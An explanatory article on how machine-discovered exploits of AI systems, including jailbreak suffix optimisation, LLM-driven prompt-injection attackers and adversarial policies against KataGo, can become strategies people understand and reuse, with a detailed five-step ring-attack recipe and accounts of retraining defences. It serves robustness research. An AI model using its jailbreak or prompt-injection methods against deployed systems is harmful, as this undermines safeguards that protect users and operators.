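# Turning machine-discovered exploits into strategies that people can understand and use

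## What does it take to understand a machine-found exploit?

An exploit is a repeatable way to make an AI system fail. All AI systems make chance errors that nobody can predict, such as a chess program misjudging a position or a chatbot getting a sum wrong. But an exploit lets someone cause a failure again, far more often than it would happen by chance. People find some exploits by hand and others with automated attacks, which are search or training procedures that look for exploits without a person choosing each attempt. The system under attack is called the victim.

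An automated attack may return a working exploit with no explanation of why it works. The exploit might be a program that beats a strong game-player or a line of text that makes a language model misbehave, and the people who ran the attack may not know which feature of it causes the failure. In that case they lack a recipe, meaning a description of the exploit that is short enough to learn and that lets a person make new working cases. A recipe lets a developer test a fix on more than the examples already found, but it also lets an attacker make new cases without the machine.

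### How machines find exploits

In games and other contests, the attacker can train an opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers took a runner that had already learned the game through self-play (practice against earlier versions of its opponent) and froze it so that it stopped learning. They then trained a new blocker against it by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward was positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The blocker had access to the runner's actions but not to the network that produced them.

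Training the new blocker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed. It won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner still failed to reach the line. An agent like this is called an adversarial policy. It learns to make one particular victim play badly without becoming good at the game.

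An attacker can vary the text given to a language model. A common aim is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) treats this as an optimisation problem. Given a request x and a desired reply y, the attacker looks for the suffix e that maximises p(y | x + e), the probability that the model produces y after reading x followed by e. The suffix doesn't have to make sense to maximise this probability, and the optimised suffix is often gibberish.

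There are too many possible strings to try them all, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) separates gradient-based methods, which estimate mathematically what small change to the text would help, from search-based methods, which mutate candidates and keep the better ones. It describes gradient-based methods as still unreliable.

An attacker can also use a second language model, which writes an attempt in ordinary language, receives the victim's response and revises. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o this way to find additions to maths problems that lead a model to a wrong answer. To save money, they first attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems. They then tried those successes on the stronger DeepSeek R1. About a fifth transferred, meaning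 that they also worked against a system other than the one on which they were found. Some of those successes were spurious. They checked the altered problems by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the originals.

By 2026 the attacking models had themselves been heavily trained. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, counts several attackers trained by reinforcement learning among the strongest recent ones. Training OpenAI's GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of the company's production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model trained alongside a set of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their task. Much of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions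 in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than the human contestants, though Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that it would miss.

These attacks can be very specific. In preliminary runs against a single defender, the attackers often settled on one narrow class of strategy. An early version that trained against nine defenders found different attacks for different models, and an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others. Instructions for exploiting one defender may therefore fail against even the most similar one.

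*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the program that generates the attacks, whereas earlier methods rewrote only the prompts. A person can read such a program, which makes it closer to a recipe than a bare string is. But the program can be any length, and someone who knows how it changes a prompt may still not know why the changed prompt works on the victim model.

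### Three tests for a recipe

In the prediction test, a person tries to say beforehand which inputs will make the victim fail. Researchers who study explanations of AI have run versions of this test for years under the name simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) requires an explanation to generalise, so that a reader can infer something about unseen inputs, and to be precise, so that those inferences are true. For example, "the model fails on this exact sentence" is precise about one input but doesn't help predict any others, while "the model fails on odd sentences" covers many inputs but will mostly be wrong.

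Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, worked out how to run the test fairly with people. Their participants, trained undergraduates, studied examples of a classifier's behaviour without explanations and predicted its output on new cases. They predicted again after being given explanations. The design kept them from reading the answer off the explanation or scoring well just by guessing the correct label. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved predictions in any setting. One added about 11 points to a baseline of 71% on tabular data, and the other added about 10 points to a baseline of 63% when the task was to predict the effect of altering an input. Participants' ratings of the explanations' quality did not predict which ones helped, so a recipe that sounds convincing may not help people either.

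In the execution test, a person who knows only the recipe must produce the failure in a new situation without machine help. In the cause test, an experimenter changes only the factor named in the recipe and checks whether the failure disappears.

Someone can easily predict a model's failures without knowing what causes them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model keeps failing on problems from one old textbook. Someone who notices this pattern will predict the failures very well. But if the model fails because the book writes its numbers as Roman numerals, rewriting the numbers will fix the problem, while deleting the book's name from the prompt will change nothing.

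Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found a gap of this sort when they tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons, the units of a neural network, in the older model GPT-2 XL. Even for the highest-scoring descriptions, the neuron was active in only 64% of the cases where the description implied it should be, and the description covered only half of the cases where the neuron was active. The researchers then replaced a neuron's value with the value it takes on a different input, and checked whether the model's output changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role that the descriptions implied. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of whole models' behaviour in a similar way. Its automated pipeline looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes a cause and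 edits the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. The paper counts only the measured results of those edits as evidence, not the "often compelling" written explanations.

The blocker that never stands up shows how a description can pass one test and fail another. A natural first recipe is "lie down where the runner can see you". Gleave and colleagues tested the part about seeing by giving the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one and changing nothing else. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker. The same change made it worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the runner's losses to the adversarial blocker depend on what it observes of its opponent's body, and that part of the description passes the cause test.

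The part of the recipe about lying down does much worse. To find out whether any unfamiliar sight would upset the runner, the researchers also tested a blocker that moved randomly and a lifeless one that exerted no control over its joints. Each won less than 1% of the time. A lifeless humanoid can hardly stay on its feet, so if lying down were enough, that blocker should have won often. Anyone relying on the description would have predicted the wrong result, and a blocker built from it would have lost. Something about the particular contortions matters, and the description leaves it out.

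### What counts as carrying out an exploit

Anyone can paste a copied string into a chat window, so an attack that works this way doesn't show that the person understands it. For text, the execution test therefore has to require the person to write a new working case from the description, without adapting the machine's output.

Games are a stricter test of understanding because the opponent's replies vary, and a memorised list of moves is no help after the first reply it does not contain. Someone who wins repeatedly must have learned something more general. This is why the Go result matters: *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Go expert studied a machine adversary's games and learned to beat top programs unaided. The robot game is harder to test this way because nobody can steer a humanoid's joints by hand. A fair test would give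 a programmer the description and ask for a controller that wins.

People can also carry out a strategy that they cannot put into words. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people move through small networks of points for rewards. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach the largest rewards later. Learning this legitimate strategy poses much the same problem as learning an exploit. In all-human groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. In other groups, the first generation included machine players, and later participants could watch replays of their predecessors' moves and copy them. The strategy spread in these groups, and people applied it to networks they had never seen. In 9 of the 15 groups, it lasted through every later generation, after the machines had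 gone. Yet only about 30 to 50% of the participants in each generation mentioned it when describing their approach in writing.

Those participants learned from demonstrations, and nobody passed on the written descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a machine's strategy by imitation, but it did not test whether a description alone would have been enough. In pilot studies, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn even by imitation.

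### Readable and legible

An exploit is legible if its recipe passes the prediction, execution and cause tests, and merely readable if a person can read the words. Papers on jailbreaks often aim for readability because filters can catch gibberish. Basani and Zhang add a condition to their optimisation problem, p_nat(x + e) ≥ γ, which requires the whole prompt to have at least probability γ of passing as natural language. This condition constrains how the text looks but does not help explain why it works.

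*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) addressed the same gap in a harmless setting, the search for prompts that make a language model do a task well. It started from the premise that nobody knew what made effective prompts work or what they had in common, even when people had written them by hand. Its method produced fluent prompts that performed about as well as gibberish ones.

The sentences that Rajeev and colleagues found to add to maths problems are easy to read: they are short, grammatical and irrelevant to the problem. In a test of three of them on 225 problems, at least one misled DeepSeek R1 on 4.5% of the problems, against 1.5% by chance. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the figure was 8%. One of the three had no measurable effect on R1 by itself, and its wording doesn't explain why it is weaker than the other two. "Add an irrelevant sentence" might still be a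 recipe that works. Testing it would require asking people to write new irrelevant sentences and counting the resulting errors. Trying the same three sentences on new problems shows only that those sentences carry over.

An exploit can also be legible without being readable. A nonsense string would be legible if somebody identified the property that makes it work and could build other strings with that property.

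### How much of the machine's advantage people keep

Execution comes in degrees, so it helps to have a number. Take an invented example. A machine makes a victim fail in 95% of its attempts. People who have learned the recipe manage it in 60% of theirs, and people without the recipe in 5%. The machine's advantage over an untaught person is 90 percentage points, and the recipe gives people 55 of them:

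(60 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 55 / 90 ≈ 61%

People with the recipe keep about 61% of the machine's advantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same arithmetic, under the name "performance gap recovered", to score a strong model trained on a weak model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

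The baseline is the easiest figure to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. Suppose untaught people already succeed in 50% of attempts. The raw comparison doesn't change, since 60 is still 63% of 95. But 50 of those 60 points were there before anyone read the recipe, so the recipe added only 10 points out of a possible 45, or 22%.

Two papers on explanations, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), measure baseline predictions without an explanation, then measure predictions again with one. When the same people do both rounds, practice may account for part of the gain. Practice can matter a good deal. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants given descriptions of an AI system's failures knew about them from the start, but those without descriptions also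 began to notice them over time. Using a separate untaught group with the same hours of practice as the baseline, like the all-human groups of Brinkmann and colleagues, avoids this problem.

The person and the machine must also get the same number of tries, because any recipe would look poor if the machine had many and the person had one. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, and the share of successes rises as the attacker gets more queries.

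The percentage also means little when the machine itself has little advantage. If the machine succeeds in 10% of attempts, people with the recipe in 9% and people without it in 5%, the people with the recipe keep 80% of an advantage of only five percentage points. Small samples make the percentage less certain still. If the 60% in the first example came from 12 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the share of the advantage that people keep could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

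## How did people learn to beat superhuman Go programs?

The best-documented case of people learning an exploit from a machine comes from Go. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and found two exploits. One makes KataGo pass too early and depends on how computers score a finished game. The other captures a ring of KataGo's stones. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who learned from the machine's games, used the ring attack.

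### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group and removes it from the board by filling its last liberty, so the group must be surrounded completely, inside and out. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it and dead if its owner can't save it.

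A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for the area they control, White gets extra points for moving second (6.5 in these experiments), and the higher score wins. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but computers need an automatic rule. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo had trained with at least as often as any other rule set. Under these rules, a stone is removed at the end only if an algorithm can prove that it is dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones and no others.

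### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. It learned to produce both through self-play. KataGo can play using the network alone, and Wang and colleagues estimate that in this mode it is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

Normally KataGo also looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions that it examines before each move is its number of visits. When it is KataGo's turn at some point in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

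V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average winning estimate over the positions already examined after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree onwards, n(c) is the number of those that come after c, and α is a constant. The V term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly explored, and it shrinks as n(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it follows the moves that look worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo tends to play the most explored move.

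The search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it relies on the network's estimates of unfinished positions. If the network misjudges some kind of position, the search will repeat the mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. This hardly matters in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Their figures are rough because they chained together results between programs and a few matches against professionals, but they estimate a large margin at 4,096 visits.

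### Training an opponent against a frozen program

The researchers trained a new player against a frozen copy of KataGo, as in the robot game with the contorted blocker. The new player started from a random network much smaller than KataGo's. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to beat KataGo, not copy it.

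They also had to change the tree search. A program that plays against itself can predict its opponent's replies using its own network. An adversary that did this against KataGo would be predicting what it would play itself, not what KataGo would play. In the researchers' adversarial tree search, the adversary picks its own moves with a formula like the one above, but draws each of the victim's replies from KataGo's network. It can therefore plan to exploit the mistakes that KataGo is likely to make.

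The researchers trained with a version of this method that simulates KataGo without any search. This version takes less computation, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. An exact version runs KataGo's full search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each search.

An adversary that starts out playing randomly would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the last stages of training for the ring attack, they kept KataGo's network fixed and raised its search in steps to 131,072 visits.

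### The passing trick

The first adversary, described in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo spread over the rest. It then plays a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. Two human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and that KataGo has won easily. Under the computer rules the stones stay, so the empty space around them borders both colours and counts for neither player, and the adversary wins with its one corner.

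The attacking program won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training that took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted that it would win by about 134 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

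Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since it works only under computer scoring. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under these rules and been set to play by them, with its optional features for human-style play switched off. That makes the loss fair, but the exploit also depends on KataGo hardly looking ahead. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Simulating KataGo's search exactly raised it to 88%, but it fell to 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits the adversary could not win. An early workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported a win rate above 80% against a nearly superhuman KataGo. The team later reran its tests of this adversary with settings closer to those of real matches, and the low figures come from the later version.

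The researchers stopped the trick with a hard-coded rule that keeps KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, which is good evidence that passing early had caused KataGo's earlier losses.

Scripted players based on a simple description of the adversary's play did much worse than the adversary itself. The researchers wrote several, including one that placed stones at random around the edge of the board. This edge player won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because White gets extra points. As Black, the scripted players almost never won, and none did well once KataGo had 4 visits. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. Its play must therefore contain something that the scripts lack, even though it looks simple.

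### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo. Gleave recalled in the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered cancelling the run but kept it going because some of its processors were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture decides the game.

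Pelrine analysed a typical win move by move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74 it spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the stones that KataGo had wrapped around that group. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved these stones with moves that, in Pelrine's judgement, someone who had played for a few months might find. In many of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

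The ring attack works even against deep search. Using only 600 visits, the adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 95.7% against the patched version. When KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo's search also ran on 1,024 parallel threads in those games, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits.

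More search helps KataGo, but the adversary learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of the adversary's wins over a KataGo with little search, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the fastest possible capture. In wins over the ten-million-visit version, the average was 8.4 moves. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

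The adversary still played Go at a novice's level. The researchers put it on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu. Amateur ranks count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. Tony Wang, also a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In those games it was planning for KataGo's replies instead of a human's, which may have weakened its play.

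It also took a long time before a person could describe the exploit. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different stages of training and found no consistent, humanly understandable strategy in the early wins. At about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building a huge group with few liberties, surrounding it with distracting threats and capturing it. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The ring attack took over at around 270 million steps, but its traps weren't deep enough to regularly beat KataGo with search until near 500 million. Stopping the run early would have produced an exploit that worked on weak versions of KataGo, but no explanation of how to carry it out.

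### The recipe

Wang and colleagues describe the strategy that Pelrine drew from these games, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer published online in February 2023, restates it for players. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Build a small group inside an area that the program controls, with barely enough room to live. Stones that already look dead can also serve.
2. Let the program surround this group, or lure it into doing so, until its surrounding stones join up in a ring.
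3. Surround the ring from outside. This outer wall can be loose, as long as the ring can't break out or connect to the program's other stones.
4. Fill the ring's liberties and make the capture certain before the program defends. It will often play elsewhere, and a player can ignore many of those moves.
5. Throughout, hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring wins the game.

In one of Pelrine's games against KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. At move 95 he set up a position in which filling the last gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

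The recipe is short, but following it requires a good knowledge of Go. In steps 3 and 4, the player must judge whether a wall will hold and who will win a race to capture, and the program makes real threats along the way. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, which the explainer compares to an international master in chess. According to Mezha.Media, he told the *Financial Times* that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

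### What people achieved with it

Pelrine played his largest set of games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that had no connection with the team and was then the strongest program playing on KGS. He won 14 of 15. He lost the other game by failing at step 5. According to the team's page *Human games*, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine also gave the same program handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 stones, which are free moves at the start of the game, and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. The handicap games are few, but they show that Pelrine relied on the exploit to win, and wasn't just playing good Go and picking up some extra wins from it.

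He won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 4,096 visits. He also beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits, though Wang and colleagues give no win rate at that setting. He had no computer help in any of these games.

However, Pelrine learned the exploit by studying the adversary's game records, which he also analysed for the team, rather than from a written recipe. His wins show that a person can carry out the exploit unaided in new games, but not that the description alone would be enough, which is what the execution test measures.

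Wang and colleagues list independent successes by other human players against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. By 2023 a player could learn the attack from a video or a written explainer. One of the paper's authors, commenting under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, pointed to a poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it nine stones. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another member recalled that a 5-kyu player had reported a success two months earlier. A 5-kyu player is much weaker than Pelrine, so the attack may not require expert skill.

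People who win tend to post their games, but most people who fail don't, so nobody knows how many tried. These reports show that Pelrine isn't the only person who can do it, but we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary player who has read the five steps would succeed.

### Is the ring really the cause?

According to the recipe, KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, and this has been easy to test by editing positions. David Wu, who created KataGo, compared positions in which KataGo's stones formed a closed ring with edited versions in which the stones still surrounded the inner group but no longer joined up. He wrote in reply to the explainer that, across many such positions, the misjudgement disappears when the ring is broken. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring and sharply changed the evaluations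 of many KataGo versions, though the same side was still winning and the best moves had not changed.

So the ring passes the cause test, at least for KataGo's evaluation of a position. The adversary's record on small boards also fits, since it built rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same boards on which it won.

The reason a ring matters is less certain. In Wu's explanation, each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the chain of stones. If a stone's eastern neighbour passes on a count of 3 and the stone has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west. This works along a chain with two ends, but around a ring the total can return to its starting point and be added again, so the network may count plenty of liberties for a ring that has almost none. Wu estimates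 that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training would hardly have penalised the error.

The explainer's author doubted that this was the whole story, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a surrounding group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. RobertJasiek objected that claims about what the network has learned about living and dead groups were guesswork. Wu agreed that his account was unproven, though elsewhere he said he was more than 70% confident in its outline. Wang and colleagues also looked for traces of the error in the network's internal activity. The recipe depends on the ring, so a player can use it without knowing how the network miscounts.

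A ring doesn't guarantee a win either. The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of building one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, often with moves it might have played anyway to tidy up a won game. "KataGo misjudges rings" therefore predicts KataGo's evaluations better than it predicts who wins. Nobody has run the prediction test formally, by showing people new positions and asking which ones KataGo will get wrong.

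Wu's comments also indicate that people had noticed the weakness before a machine learned to exploit it. In the forum thread, he recalled that the weakness with rings had first come to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that he had then found the same errors in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, a third program. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their adversary. Until the adversary did it, nobody had known that a player could regularly bring about such positions from an empty board against a program trying to win. Steps 1 to 3 of the recipe come from the adversary.

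### Did the recipe transfer better than the machine?

The researchers also tried the adversary on two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are far below its 97.3% against KataGo, but they are remarkable for a novice-level player. Gleave and McLean's team think even the best humans would struggle to win 1% of games against such programs.

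Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero, a much higher rate than the adversary's 8 in 132. Nine games is a small sample, and his true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The adversary's true win rate is probably no higher than 12%, and a player with a 12% chance of winning each game would win six or more out of nine about once in 5,500 tries.

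But Pelrine played Leela Zero at only 4,096 visits. The adversary played it at up to 40,000, according to the transfer page of the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Deeper search makes a program harder to exploit, so the difference in visits may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, more than the adversary faced. Without a count of his attempts at that level, his win shows only that the attack can succeed there.

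The adversary was also handicapped because its search simulated KataGo's replies even when it was playing Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so its opponent kept making moves that the search hadn't predicted. Pelrine knew which program he was playing and could adjust from one game to the next, whereas the adversary couldn't adapt. Wu thought that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people are better at the exploit in general.

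One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, an experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and human players use the attack, suggested a reason for the difference. The programs all misjudge the same final positions, but on the way there they choose differently among nearly equal moves. The adversary had learned which moves KataGo prefers, so it left openings that KataGo would never use but that another program could take by chance, without detecting any danger. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often blundered it away several times before winning again. Human players were less reliable at setting up the ring, but once they were winning they closed off the opponent's ways out, so the commenter thought the human version of the attack would transfer better.

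This is one observer's impression, but it fits the other evidence. Wu found the same misjudgements in other programs, so they share the weakness. The adversaries' skill was narrow even within the KataGo family. An adversary trained against the strongest KataGo network did worse against an older, weaker one, and the reverse was also true. The five steps leave out KataGo's habits, because Pelrine couldn't have memorised them all and a description that included them would be far too long. They mostly describe the weakness that other programs share. If this is right, the recipe is less precise against KataGo than the machine's strategy, but works against more programs.

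The precision can't be measured, though. The table sets out who played what.

| Victim | Machine adversary | People |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, the network that the adversary trained against | 973 of 1,000 at 4,096 visits; 72% of 50 games at ten million | No reported win rate |
| KataGo, newer tournament network | No reported win rate | Pelrine won at 100,000 visits; no rate given |
| JBXKata005 | No reported win rate | Pelrine won 14 of 15, and won with 3, 5 and 9 stones given |
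| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 at up to 40,000 visits | Pelrine won 6 of 9 at 4,096 visits, and won at 100,000; no rate given for the latter |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 at 80,000 simulated continuations per move | Other players won; no rate given |

No row of the table gives win rates for the person and the machine against the same victim at the same settings. Pelrine's 93% on KGS and the adversary's 97% therefore don't establish that he kept about 96% of the machine's advantage. He played JBXKata005, someone else's custom build, under the server's normal conditions, although Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* described the program he beat 14 times simply as KataGo. His 14 wins in 15 games are also consistent with a true win rate as low as 68%. For Leela Zero, the formula gives more than 1,000%, because the unadapted machine had so little advantage.

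A fair test would need few resources by the standards of this research. It would take one program at one setting, an adversary trained against it, and two groups of equally strong players, only one of which had read the recipe. The team's follow-up study came no closer to this, because Pelrine beat a retrained KataGo network at 1 visit, while a machine adversary faced the same network at 4,096 and 65,536 visits.

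## Could people still win after the Go programs were retrained?

At least one person could still win. The team disclosed the ring attack to KataGo's developers in December 2022, and KataGo soon began training on examples of it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested whether that defence and two others had made Go programs safe. For every defended program, the researchers trained a new adversary that won a large share of its games against it, and most of these adversaries still captured a ring. Pelrine, who had learned the original attack, then beat two of the defended programs without computer help.

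Exploits should have been easy to fix in Go. The programs play far better than any person, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Perfect play has no weaknesses, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to resist exploits. The developers also already knew the steps of the attack they had to defend against.

### What would count as a fix

Tseng and colleagues propose human robustness as a standard for such a fix. The definition uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who watches a program play and can have a person of ordinary skill make some of its moves instead. The program is human robust if the observer can find no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result than the program.

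The observer picks the moment, so the person doesn't have to foresee where the program will go wrong, but they must still choose their moves without hindsight. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead. This might happen to block an attack, but they would lose that protection as soon as they learned to play better. The standard also depends on the program's opponents, which here are adversaries that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing power while running the program's network on any position.

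None of the defended programs met the standard. Against the ring attacks, a person taking over from the program could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was captured. The researchers think an amateur would defend correctly almost every time, though they base this on the positions rather than on a trial with amateurs.

### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions that imitated the adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides from there, so its network could learn how such positions turn out. As online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added positions with those too, and the share of games that started this way rose to a few tenths of a percent.

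After retraining, the May 2023 network played without search and beat the adversary that the positions came from in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which they estimate is superhuman from 64 visits upwards. They trained two adversaries:

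- The continuous adversary builds a ring. It gets its name from its training, during which the researchers kept replacing its victim with the latest version of KataGo. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.
- The gift adversary uses no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits was down to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

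The researchers responded with the big adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They made it by training an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of work by a standard graphics processor). Training KataGo's network took about 41,500 GPU-days. Including the older adversary's training, the attack took 9% of the computing power used to train KataGo's network.

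### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had responded to attacks as people reported them. Tseng and colleagues also tried a faster, automated version of this process. They trained the 2022 KataGo network against a frozen copy of the original adversary until the network's win rate levelled off. Next they trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the cycle until they had nine new KataGo networks and nine new adversaries. Only 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. The rest were self-play, which preserved its skill at ordinary Go.

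At 256 visits, each new victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it could still beat the earlier adversaries. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played badly by normal standards.

The ninth adversary was the last, and no victim trained against it. It won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

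A real attacker would probably not have the intermediate versions of the victim to train against, so the researchers also trained two adversaries without them. Both attacks use rings. The atari adversary, named after the Go term for a group with one liberty left, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It gets the victim to hold its ring together with bamboo joints, a shape normally very hard to cut. In one game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring by move 102. The adversary finally threatens to split a joint, and the victim connects it, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and loses the whole ring. The stall adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

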